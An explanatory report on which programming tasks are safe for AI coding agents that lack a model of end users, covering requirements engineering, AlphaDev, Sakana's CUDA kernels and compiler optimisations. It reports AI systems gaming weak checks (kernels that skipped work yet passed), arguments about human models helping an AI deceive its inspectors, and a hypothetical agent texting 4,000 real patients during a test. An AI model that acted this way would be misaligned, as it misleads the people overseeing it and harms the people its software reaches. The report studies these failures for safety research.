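# Which programming tasks are safe for AI coding agents that have no model of end users

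## Coding agents without a model of people, and why programming is a middle case

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs it. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "add a search box to the customer list". The agent reads the existing files, edits some of them, runs the program and its tests, and uses any error messages to try again. Today's agents combine a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, with tools that let the model open files and run commands. The end users, who work with the finished software, usually have no contact with the agent.

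A human model is any part of an AI system that represents what people want, believe, notice or do. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building capable systems with as little human modeling as possible, because such systems would be worse at deceiving and manipulating people. But they might also hurt people without detecting it, since nothing inside them represents a person who could get hurt.

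How much the lack of a model of people matters depends on the work. A mathematical proof is right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about it, and a proof checker (a program that goes through the steps) can determine which. Selling insurance by phone consists entirely of dealing with people. Programming is in between because tests can check much of the code, but whether the code does harm also depends on who uses it, who attacks it, whose data it holds and where it runs.

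This danger is modest compared with much of what AI safety researchers worry about. The agent does harm because its objective leaves out effects on people, not because it is hostile or seeks power. Suppose the objective counts only whether the tests pass and how fast the program runs. Two programs that pass the same tests at the same speed then score the same, even if one lacks a safeguard and wakes four thousand people in the middle of the night. The agent will often choose whichever program is easier to write, which tends to be the one without the safeguard.

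### The argument for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for caution about using human models in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. It observes that many safety researchers expect such a system to learn what people value from what they say, do and approve of. The paper distinguishes what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as giving a yes or no after a quick look. A human model captures the judging procedures, and most of the trouble comes from differences between those procedures and people's real preferences.

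Their example is a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers run the AGI on invented city data and inspect its designs and supporting arguments, which all look reasonable. They must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city. A design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design if the system has no human model. With a human model, the system may have made the design look good by fitting it to the inspectors, which would make the inspection less independent.

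Suppose a system without a human model produces 100 designs, 20 of them good, and inspectors approve 18 of the good ones and 8 of the 80 bad ones. An approved design then has an 18/26 chance of being good, or about 69 per cent. If an accurate model of what inspectors like lets the system get 40 of the bad designs approved, that chance falls to 18/58, or about 31 per cent, even though the inspectors are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies for an exam using past papers instead of learning the subject. As the student's mark rises, it becomes a less reliable measure of what they know.

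Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out the human model does not remove the problem entirely. People who reject a bad-looking design will rework the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for systems whose output passes inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts between versions of the system and not inside each one.

Their other main argument is that bugs can do more harm in a system that models people. If a programming slip reverses the sign of the objective, so that the system minimises what it should maximise, a system built around solving puzzles avoids solving them, while one built around human satisfaction works against it, with detailed knowledge of how. A good psychological model also helps a system predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, which makes it easier to get around their security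 or hide things from them. And a system that encodes human values accurately gives outsiders something to threaten. They add two more speculative reasons. A detailed simulation of people might itself be a being whose treatment matters morally, and modelling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they consider the added risk from such parts small.

The argument about inspection applies when a person judges the result, but in programming a machine often does part of the judging. An oracle is whatever decides that a program's output is right, and it can be a test, a proof checker, an older program or a person. An agent gains nothing by representing reviewers' tastes when the oracle is a proof checker, so a human model adds little risk of poor work passing inspection. If the oracle is a person looking at a screen, a human model helps the agent serve the end user but also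 helps it get poor work past the reviewer. This is a problem for the whole proposal, because the case for leaving out the human model is strongest on many of the tasks where leaving it out most reduces the quality of the work.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several drawbacks to leaving out human models. It is unclear how to put such a system to good use, because what people want is exactly the information that would direct it towards useful behaviour. People, or another system without human models, must turn each useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. Precise objectives are fragile, since the person who writes one down usually leaves out something people care about. This is why researchers moved towards vaguer instructions and left the machine to work out the meaning. For some tasks, a human model may also give the best performance. They also raise the difficulty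 that even abstract tasks carry traces of the people who set them, which is discussed later in connection with training. They do not present their argument against human models as decisive. They advise designers to decide early whether to include a human model, because one is worth building very well or not at all.

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described what such a system might look like under current machine learning. The proposal, called STEM AI, is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes) to make sure it represents nothing outside those subjects.

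Hubinger doubts that the training objective alone would make such a system safe. He thinks that, in the limit, the best solver of STEM problems would probably adopt subgoals that are useful for almost any aim and put it in conflict with people. The hope is that the lack of human models makes this easier to prevent in practice. A model confined to its sandbox could still build other models that take the outside world into account. The narrow scope also limits the system's usefulness, although he notes that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enormous benefits. STEM AI could not help with research on aligning AI with human values, since its safety comes from not representing humans.

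Hubinger's examples are theorem proving, protein folding and nanotechnology. It is far from obvious that software engineering belongs on the same list, because whether a program is good often depends on what its users want, while how a protein folds does not depend on what anyone wants.

### What counts as human-blind

In this report, a coding agent is human-blind if it writes, runs and changes code but has no model of the people the code affects. Three other conditions can produce the same bad program, and they need different remedies.

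A human-blind agent, which has no model of people, differs from an indifferent one. An indifferent agent may represent people in great detail while its objective gives their welfare no weight, which is roughly the position of a swindler. It could use that knowledge to pursue its objective, for instance by burying a doubtful change in a long file because reviewers skim long files. A human-blind agent has no such knowledge to use. Engineers can try to fix an indifferent agent by changing its objective so that people count, but this won't work on a blind agent because it has no representation of people for the new objective to refer to.

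Ignorance of the developer is separate from ignorance of end users, and an agent might represent the developer quite well and the end users not at all. To act on "make this page less cluttered", it needs some idea of what the developer means by clutter, but it can have that idea without knowing anything about a person with poor eyesight who will later use the page. The benefits that Kumar and Garrabrant hope for depend largely on the agent's ignorance of the developers who inspect its work, while the harms at issue here come from its ignorance of the people who use that work. An agent that models developers but not end users can therefore still mislead its overseers and inadvertently harm the public. Getting the full safety benefit requires withholding information about the developer too, and developers then have to write their requests as precise statements instead of casual English.

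The last condition is a lack of information. An agent with a rich model of people will still text real patients if nobody mentions that the phone numbers in the database are real. One sentence from the developer fixes this, because the agent can work out what follows from it. The same sentence doesn't help a blind agent until someone translates it into the agent's own terms, such as "while the test flag is on, no value from the phone column may reach the function that sends messages". This suggests a rough way to tell the conditions apart. A developer can state the missing fact about people in ordinary words and see whether the code improves. If it does, the agent lacked information. If only the translated version helps, the agent is more likely blind.

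### Requirements, specifications and the facts that join them

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before coding agents existed. Programs kept doing exactly what their programmers had specified while failing the people who had paid for them. Requirements engineering is the part of software work concerned with what a program is for. In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which gave the problem a vocabulary that the field still uses.

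The scheme divides everything into the machine, which the developers will build, and the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students that draws on the 1997 paper, sorts statements about the environment by grammatical mood. Some describe the world as it is regardless of the machine. Others describe the world as people would like the machine to make it. Out of this come three kinds of statement:

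- A requirement, R, says what people need to be true in the world once the software is in use.
- A specification, S, says how the program must behave at its interface, so that one can check it without looking at the world beyond.
- Domain assumptions, K, are facts about the world, often about people, that must hold if meeting the specification is to meet the requirement.

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives the relation between them in one line:

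K, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. If the domain assumptions hold and the program meets its specification, the requirement is satisfied. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) adds that the specification S must be consistent with the domain assumptions K. Without this condition, a specification that contradicts the domain assumptions would "prove" every requirement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

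The line leaves out the program itself, which has to satisfy S. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, lists the checks that the full argument needs: whether the program, on a particular computer, satisfies the specification; whether the specification satisfies the requirements (R), given the domain assumptions (K); and whether the analysts have found all the relevant requirements and domain facts. With a precise enough specification, he writes, the first check is "entirely objective, and could conceivably be automated". A human-blind agent can do that check. It might also do the second if somebody has written K and R as formulas, because proving an entailment with a theorem prover doesn't require knowing what the symbols refer to. But it cannot tell whether the formulas about people are true, or notice that one is missing.

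A worked example shows where the facts come in. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, considers a car whose handbrake releases itself. The requirement is that the brake releases when the motor speeds up. Software has no direct access to motors or brakes. It reads one variable, motor.Regime, and sets another, handBrakeCtrl. So the pieces look like this:

- R: MotorRaising → HandbrakeReleased
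- S: motor.Regime = 'up' → handBrakeCtrl = 'off'
- K: motor.Regime = 'up' ↔ MotorRaising, and handBrakeCtrl = 'off' ↔ HandbrakeReleased

Replacing each variable in S with the physical event that K pairs with it gives R, which ties the brake's release to the motor speeding up. But the driver needs the brake to release when she wants to start, and only then. Deriving that requirement from R means also assuming that the motor speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to start. The first assumption fails on a hot day, when the air conditioning speeds up the motor. The brake then releases when nobody wants to drive, even though the program meets its specification.

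The assumption that failed there concerned an engine. Van Lamsweerde's other case is a serious incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. It may have stemmed from the assumption that a plane's wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres slide on water. So K is not always about people, and a human-blind agent with a good knowledge of physics could in principle have questioned both assumptions. The assumption about the accelerator, by contrast, predicts what a driver will do, and the software cannot make her do it. Van Lamsweerde calls such assumptions expectations and notes that they may need enforcing by other means, such as written procedures for people to follow. He also points out that security requirements involve considering attackers, and that it is hard to say where to stop. The designer of a handbrake, for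 example, may or may not need to think about car thieves.

Easterbrook gives a clearer example of software failing because of how people behave. The requirement is that only authorised staff enter a building, and the specification is that the door unlocks when someone enters a valid password. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if staff remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That may well be true in an office. In a care home for the elderly, residents who cannot remember their passwords share them, and the lock no longer controls who enters. The program and the specification are identical in both buildings, so no test of the software could reveal the problem, which comes from the residents' behaviour.

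Zave, summarising the 1997 paper on her website, writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Taken at face value, that leaves a human-blind agent with little to contribute to requirements wherever the environment consists mostly of people. The agent could still implement a specification. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, the work on requirements is complete once someone has found a suitable K and S, and what remains is largely the technical matter of implementing S. Human-blind programming would therefore be safe if someone who understands people wrote a sound specification and the agent built to it.

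People may not be able to keep their side of that bargain. Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005), in *A roadmap of problem frames research*, stress that people can check requirements and domain knowledge only informally, because these describe an informal world. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, concludes that checking requirements for consistency and completeness depends heavily on knowledge of the domain. Easterbrook holds that for most systems nobody can fully separate the problem from its solution. Users who see an early version will think of things they had never asked for. For much software, no project completes the specification before coding starts.

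### Three kinds of program

In 1980, Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how software changes over the years, proposed a classification of programs that comes close to identifying in advance which ones allow such a specification. Adrian Colyer's summary, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), quotes the main passages.

An S-program is a program whose function is completely defined by a specification, such as a routine that sorts numbers. The programmer only has to solve the stated problem correctly, and K matters little.

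A P-program, such as a weather forecasting program, solves a real-world problem, and both the statement of the problem and the solution are approximations. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) allows that the problem itself may have a precise formulation, but like the other summaries it says the solution has to be approximate. If the results fit the world badly, the program has to change, even when it does what its author intended. Many of the facts that matter for a P-program are physical, so the type does not by itself rule out an agent with no model of people.

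E-programs, in Lehman's phrase, "mechanize a human or societal activity", such as payroll or hospital booking. An E-program becomes part of the world it models and changes that world by running. Once a booking system sends reliable reminders, patients may stop keeping diaries. An outage that would have done no harm in the first month would then cause missed appointments in the twelfth, because the program itself has changed the domain assumptions. Lehman concludes that a proof of correctness for an E-program may be formally sound but useless, because the program is judged by how it behaves in operation.

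Most commercial software is E-type, but Lehman writes that a designer can always keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module can be an S-program. If he is right, an agent with no model of people could build even a hospital booking system, one fully specified module at a time.

The claim is plausible, but someone still has to divide the program into modules and specify each one, and those decisions draw on knowledge of people. A module that fills in a message template has a complete specification if it says "put the clinic's name in the second blank." Whether there should be a second blank is a question about patients, and nobody working only on the module will face it. Lehman himself treats the modules as complete and correct only for the moment, so someone has to notice when the world changes and divide the program again.

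### A clinic's text-message reminders

A hypothetical addiction clinic in New York wants to remind patients of their appointments by text message. The requirement is that each patient hears about the appointment in time to keep or cancel it, and is not harmed by the reminder. The developer's specification for the agent is only that, two days before each appointment, at the same clock time, the program must send the telephone company's gateway a message with the clinic's name, the date and the hour.

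Scheduling a reminder across a clock change is harder than it looks, but well within the ability of an agent with no model of people. Clocks in New York went back an hour on Sunday 2 November 2025. An appointment at 9:00 on Monday 3 November is at 14:00 in universal time. The reminder should go out at 9:00 on Saturday, which is 13:00 in universal time because the clocks had not yet changed. A program that subtracts 48 hours from the appointment time sends it at 14:00 instead, so patients get it at 10:00, an hour late. One test with that date exposes the error. To correct it, the agent needs a table of clock changes but doesn't need to know what a patient is. Legislatures decide when clocks change, so the table ultimately depends on people, but someone has already recorded those decisions as data.

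Suppose the arithmetic is right and every test passes. A text message arrives on a patient's phone, which is lying on the kitchen table, and her brother reads the name of an addiction clinic on the lock screen. The message meets the specification, which asked for the clinic's name. But the argument from the specification (S) to the requirement (R) depends on the assumption that only the patient sees the text, which is false in many households.

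Another patient has moved to Boston and changed doctors, and he wants the messages to stop. The specification covers when to send reminders but not how to stop them, so the program has no opt-out and sends him a reminder, on time, for each appointment that nobody cancelled. A functional test checks that a program does what was asked on ordinary inputs, so it will not detect the absence of a feature that nobody asked for.

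In the third case, the harm happens before the software is finished. The agent runs the whole system once to confirm that messages go out. The database it can reach is the production one, the live system that real people depend on, rather than a copy for development or testing. At 3 a.m. New York time, the gateway accepts 4,000 messages and returns no errors, so the test passes. A careful reviewer might have caught the lock-screen problem or the missing opt-out before release, but no code review could have come early enough to prevent this harm, because it came from running the code during development.

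Each of these problems is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it. The fixes are to leave the clinic's name out of the message, send nothing more to a number that has replied STOP, and never call the real gateway from a test. A blind agent can follow all of these rules, and a test can check them. It is harder to know when the list is complete. Two patients may share a phone, or a patient may have died last week while her appointment is still in the calendar and her husband now has her phone. People have probably already made most of the mistakes in something as common as appointment reminders, and a good checklist could collect them, but there is no such record for a new kind of product.

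Human programmers regularly forget these things too. But a programmer has a phone and relatives, so she may realize at any point in the project what a message on a lock screen can give away. A blind agent can't realize this, so it can take patients into account only in ways that someone else thought of first.

### Reading evidence from agents that are not blind

Nearly all measurements of coding agents come from systems that are not human-blind. Developers build today's agents on models trained on human text, which is full of what people want, notice and resent. Kumar and Garrabrant say that an AI trained in a computer-generated environment seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Narrow systems such as AlphaDev, a program that searched for faster sorting routines, are closer to being human-blind than any general coding agent. Conclusions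 about blind agents therefore have to be inferred from research on other agents, whose failures support different inferences than their successes.

Suppose one of today's agents gets the clinic's request and leaves out the opt-out, even though its training text very likely included many messages ending in "reply STOP". The request did not convey the need for an opt-out. Given the same request, an agent without a model of people would have had less information to work from, so it would probably have made the same mistake.

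Suppose instead that the agent adds the opt-out unasked. This is good for the patients, but it doesn't show that the task is safe for an agent with no model of people, because this agent may well have taken the idea from what it had learned about people and their phones.

Both halves of the rule have exceptions. If the developer explicitly asked for an opt-out and the agent implemented it badly, the failure is one of competence, and a more competent blind agent might do better. Some failures may also come from the training data. A model that learns from human code also learns human shortcuts, and a blind agent trained differently might lack the bad habits as well as the useful knowledge. A success does carry over when the oracle alone was enough to single out a safe program. In the clock-change example, a test rejects the wrong hour regardless of what the agent represents about patients.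 A useful question about any success is therefore whether a harmful program would have passed the same checks.

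## Sorting routines found by AlphaDev: code with a complete specification

If any programming task is safe for an agent with no model of people, sorting a short list of numbers should be. The routine receives some numbers and must return the same numbers from smallest to largest. That is nearly the whole specification, so the routine is one of Lehman's fully specified programs. AlphaDev, a system built at Google DeepMind, was a coding agent with no model of people, and it found faster sorting routines without learning from any human text.

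### How AlphaDev searched

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the search for faster sorting routines into a single-player game in which the player writes a program one machine instruction at a time. Each instruction is a small step, such as copying a number from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), comparing two registers, or copying a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way.

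The state of the game consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on a fixed set of inputs. An action adds one legal instruction to the end of the program. The reward depends on correctness and speed. To score correctness, the game runs the program on test lists and compares the results with the sorted lists. To score speed, it either subtracts a penalty for every instruction or measures the running time on real processors. The player wins by producing a correct, fast program within a limited number of moves.

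One wrong instruction can make the whole program incorrect, and there are far too many possible programs to try them all. So AlphaDev used the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess and Go. A neural network takes in the state, gives a probability for each possible next instruction, and predicts how correct and how fast the finished program will be. A tree search uses these numbers to explore promising continuations more often. The network then learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search better.

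Part of the network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but its input was encoded machine instructions. AlphaDev trained from scratch on data it generated by playing the game, which included no comments, manuals or bug reports. People chose the game, the tests and the routines to beat, so their purposes shaped the result. But nothing in the training would have led AlphaDev to represent what a person wants or notices.

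AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three numbers that takes 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-designed routine. It cut the routine for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42, and only matched the existing 28 for four. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a brute-force search over roughly 10^32 programs, using shortcuts to skip most of them, and concluded that no correct three-number routine in their setting is shorter than 17 instructions. Knowledge of people therefore could not have made that routine shorter.

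The team translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and programming libraries. Its maintainers accepted them into LLVM's C++ standard library, the first change to that sorting code in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues report speed improvements of up to 70 per cent on lists of five elements and about 1.7 per cent on lists of more than 250,000. The gain is much smaller on long lists because the short routines are only one step among many in sorting them.

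Sources disagree about how much of this gain came from AlphaDev's discoveries. In *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), Danila Kutenin, a Google engineer who blogs as Danlark, thinks nearly all of it came from switching to code without branches, which runs the same instructions whatever the data. Programmers already knew how to write such code. He thinks the instructions AlphaDev saved hardly show up in measurements. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the switch to code without branches and the saved instructions.

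### AlphaEvolve and the return of language models

Unlike AlphaDev, DeepMind's later systems of this kind use language models trained on human writing. FunSearch, from 2023, used them to write single functions of up to about 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general successor, in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program and an evaluator written by the user scores each new version. The system returns the best versions to the language models for further changes. Among other results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, instead of the 49 needed by the method that had been standard for 56 years.

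The agent takes instructions in English, and a sample prompt tells the model to act as an expert software developer. Scoring can also depend partly on human taste. Novikov and colleagues write that a user who cares about something hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity, can have a language model grade it.

Later systems have kept this design. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source successors built around language models, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) adds another, which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports uses in chip design, databases and delivery routes. AlphaDev is therefore now a historical case, and evidence from its successors needs the same caution as evidence from any agent that has learned from human text.

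Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems that a machine can grade. Even so, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Sorting is unusual because people worked out its constraints and scoring rules long ago.

### Checking a sort of three numbers

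The classic way to sort a few numbers is a sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the left one is larger. Three steps are enough to sort three numbers. The first compares the second and third positions, the next compares the first and third, and the last compares the first and second.

By a textbook result called the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. Checking a three-input network therefore takes only 2³ = 8 tests, even though there are infinitely many lists of three numbers.

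| Input | After comparing 2nd and 3rd | After comparing 1st and 3rd | After comparing 1st and 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

Every row ends in order, so the network is correct. Without the last step, six of the eight rows would still end in order, so a tester who tried only those six would approve a broken routine.

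To see why the principle holds, suppose a network fails to sort some list and outputs a 7 just before a 4. Replace every input of 7 or more with a 1 and every other input with a 0. Whenever the network compares two of the original numbers, their replacements are either in the same order or equal, and swapping equal values changes nothing. The zeros and ones therefore end up where the original numbers did, with a 1 just before a 0 in place of the 7 and the 4. So a network that fails on some list also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

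The argument applies only to programs made entirely of compare-and-swap steps. AlphaDev's programs use separate compare and copy instructions, and a program built from those can lose or duplicate a number. For example, a routine could put the smallest of three inputs first and the largest last, then fill the middle with the first input if the first two are equal and with the third input otherwise. This routine sorts all eight lists of zeros and ones, because the rule always picks the value that occurs at least twice. But given 1, 2, 3, it returns 1, 3, 3.

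Code like this needs a longer but still finite check. If a program only compares and copies its inputs, its behaviour depends only on which inputs are larger, smaller or equal. Three values can be arranged in 13 ways: 6 with all values different, 6 with exactly two equal (3 choices of pair, each above or below the remaining value), and 1 with all equal. Testing one example of each is enough. The faulty routine passes nine of these tests and fails four.

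The test cases have to include ties. Suppose a routine sorts three numbers by counting how many inputs are smaller than each number and putting the number that many places after the first position. It handles all six orderings of different values correctly. But given 2, 2, 1, it puts both 2s in the second position and nothing in the third.

Mankowitz and colleagues describe testing three-element programs on all unsorted sequences of that length, and they published exhaustive tests with the finished routines. Exhaustive testing takes little computation for short lists, since five values have 541 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, counting ties, but a routine for lists of any length needs a proof instead.

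This check requires no facts about people. The tester needs the meaning of "smaller than", the 13 cases, and a processor that carries out its instructions as documented. AlphaDev could not have raised its score by making a program look good to anyone, and a program that returns a wrong answer fails regardless of who would have used it. The check covers only the answer, not whether a program's running time could reveal the data. The next section discusses that problem in connection with compilers.

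### When the check itself is weak

AlphaDev also sped up a routine that unpacks integers from Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, but its correctness check there was not exhaustive. The check used 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, so a program could fail on a rare input and still get a perfect correctness score. Choosing those inputs also required some knowledge of how people commonly use the routine, which AlphaDev could not have supplied.

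Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, showed in February 2025 how badly a weak check can mislead. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, to replace standard operations in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times (Import AI, 2025), but some of the kernels were bogus because the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation.

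According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, which reposts a news report, a single user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Sakana conceded the main point in a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes in its evaluation code, and promised to revise its results.

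The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes the usual tricks found in generated programs. Some programs call PyTorch's existing fast routines instead of doing the work themselves. Others contain a new kernel but never run it. Still others do nothing, which makes them very fast, and pass because the checker reads their output from memory that still holds the right answer.

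*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's verification with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and proposes a stricter benchmark. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000, but does not rely on the archive's "correct" labels. For each of 59 problems, it takes the fastest kernel labelled correct, reviews it for cheating, and moves on to the next if it fails.

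Sakana's system was not blind, but blind agents would very probably fail in the same way. Exploiting leftover memory takes no knowledge of people, and any search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find such an exploit if it runs long enough. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns systems that learn to please human inspectors, and the inspector here was a program.

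Repairing the check doesn't require facts about people either. Engineers can clear the memory before each run, use fresh inputs, and confirm that the new kernel executes. The Sakana case is therefore consistent with the claim that an agent with no model of end users can do fully specified work safely, provided that the check enforces the specification. Someone still has to question whether it does, and a hundredfold speed-up over well-tuned code was a good reason to question it.

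### Correct code that broke other programs

A harder objection is that code can meet its specification and still break the programs that use it. In the library that adopted AlphaDev's routines, Google's engineers wanted to replace much of std::sort, the standard C++ sorting function, with a faster design. The new version was correct but broke many programs.

The trouble came from ties. Two equal integers are interchangeable, so their order cannot matter, but programmers also sort records by one field, such as a clinic's appointments by hour. If two patients are due at 9:00, std::sort may put either first. Suppose the receptionist's computer and the doctor's computer each sort the day's list and refer to patients by row number. This works for years because both run the same routine. Then one computer gets the new version, which swaps the two 9:00 patients, and the doctor opens the wrong record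 even though both lists are correctly sorted.

Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

Kutenin reports that Google engineers looked for such dependence by adding a debugging mode to std::sort that shuffled the list before sorting it. A program that relies on the order of ties will eventually fail a test because of the shuffling, which doesn't affect programs that rely only on the specification. The engineers ran all of Google's tests dozens of times and found a couple of thousand that depended on unspecified order. Fixing them took about a year, and in a few places Google had to temporarily restore the old routine so that teams could migrate.

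Many of the failures were in golden tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy and report any difference, whether or not it matters. Kutenin writes that this made the migration almost impossible to automate, because his team could not know which results the users wanted. Some teams switched to std::stable_sort, which keeps tied elements in their original order but ran 10 to 15 per cent slower in Google's benchmarks. Others realised their program had a different fault and asked for another fix.

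Callers can also break the rules. C++ lets the programmer supply the comparison, and std::sort works properly only if that comparison is consistent. For example, it must never put an element before itself. Kutenin found real code that broke every one of these rules. A faulty comparison could work on 30 simple elements and crash on 31, because the library used a different method for longer lists. Programmers had tested only short lists. Kutenin (2023), in slides on the same project, says this caused an outage somewhere at Google every few months.

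In the scheme from requirements engineering, the specification S is that std::sort returns the same elements in an order that fits the caller's comparison, and the requirement R is that the programs calling it keep working. S ensures R only under two domain assumptions: callers supply consistent comparisons, and they rely on nothing that S leaves open. Both assumptions are about what programmers do, and both were false at Google. The 13-case check establishes S for three elements but doesn't test either assumption.

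An agent with no model of end users could still do much of the work. By shuffling the input and running the callers' tests, it can find code that depends on the order of tied elements without knowing why somebody wrote it that way. But it can't choose between two outputs that both satisfy the specification when a user cares which one appears. It would have to ask, or follow a cautious rule such as keeping the old routine for every program that fails the tests.

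The method also depends on being able to run the users' tests. Google could run its own, but the maintainers of a public library cannot run everyone else's, so LLVM offers the shuffle as an option that users can switch on. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes similar measures elsewhere in the project, such as varying the order in which some data structures list their contents so that nobody comes to rely on a particular order. This is easier for new code than for old. As MaskRay notes, debuggers and some other tools need certain outputs to stay stable, so maintainers still have to know who is using an output before they randomise it.

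## Compilers that remove the erasing of secrets: correct code that helps an attacker

A compiler turns a programmer's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise, replacing the programmer's instructions with more efficient ones that give the same results. The job resembles AlphaDev's, and its specification is nearly as exact. Under the rules of the programming language, the optimised program must compute what the source code computes. People designed each optimisation, but the compiler applies it with no model of the people whose data a program handles. What compilers do to security code is therefore fairly direct evidence about programming without such a model.

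### A password left in memory

The C function below is adapted from an example in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015).

```
char *password_hash(void) {
    char pwd[64];
    fgets(pwd, sizeof pwd, stdin);   // read the password
    char *hash = sha1_of(pwd);       // use it
    memset(pwd, 0, sizeof pwd);      // overwrite it with zeros
    return hash;
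}
```

The function reads a password into a 64-byte block of memory, computes the password's hash (a kind of fingerprint), fills the block with zeros, and returns only the hash. The zeros matter because a program doesn't clear a function's memory when the function returns. If a bug elsewhere lets an outsider read the program's memory, or the program crashes and saves its memory to a file, whoever gets that data can search it for passwords.

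An optimising compiler, however, deletes the line that writes the zeros. Under the rules of C, the variable pwd stops existing when the function returns, and nothing reads it between the overwriting and the return, so the zeros cannot affect any result. This deletion is called dead store elimination. A store is an instruction that writes a value, and it is dead if nothing reads the value afterwards. GCC, a widely used compiler, does this by default whenever optimisation is on. Writing the zeros in a loop, one byte at a time, doesn't help, because those stores are dead too.

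Deleting the line doesn't change the hash that the function returns for any password, so functional tests would pass even if they covered every possible password. In the Sakana case, by contrast, better tests would have exposed the bogus kernels.

### What the proofs of correctness leave out

Researchers have formally proved that dead store elimination is correct, and D'Silva and colleagues ask why the proof doesn't protect the password. They describe such proofs as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the optimised program, and the compiler writer must find a run of the original program that looks the same to an observer. If the compiler writer can always find one, the two programs are equivalent.

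The winner depends on what the observer can see. In the usual proofs, the observer sees only a function's inputs and outputs, and the writer wins. If the observer can also see what remains in memory afterwards, the analyst wins by choosing a run in which the compiled program leaves a password there, since the original program always leaves zeros. The method of proof is the same in both cases. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the usual proof shows that the compiler meets its specification, but keeping the password secret also depends on the domain assumption that no attacker can read leftover memory.

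D'Silva and colleagues call this the correctness-security gap and find it in several other standard optimisations. In one example, a program loads a secret only after checking that it is running with the right privileges. To make the program faster, the compiler may load the secret first and wipe it if the check fails. In another, a programmer multiplies two numbers to get the size of a memory block, then checks whether the result was too large to store correctly, which is called an overflow. The C standard doesn't define what happens on such an overflow, so the compiler may assume it never occurs and delete the check.

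Programmers disagree about whether any of this counts as a compiler bug. According to *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, compiler developers expect users to understand all the assumptions in the language's rules, but users may wrongly assume their code is secure.

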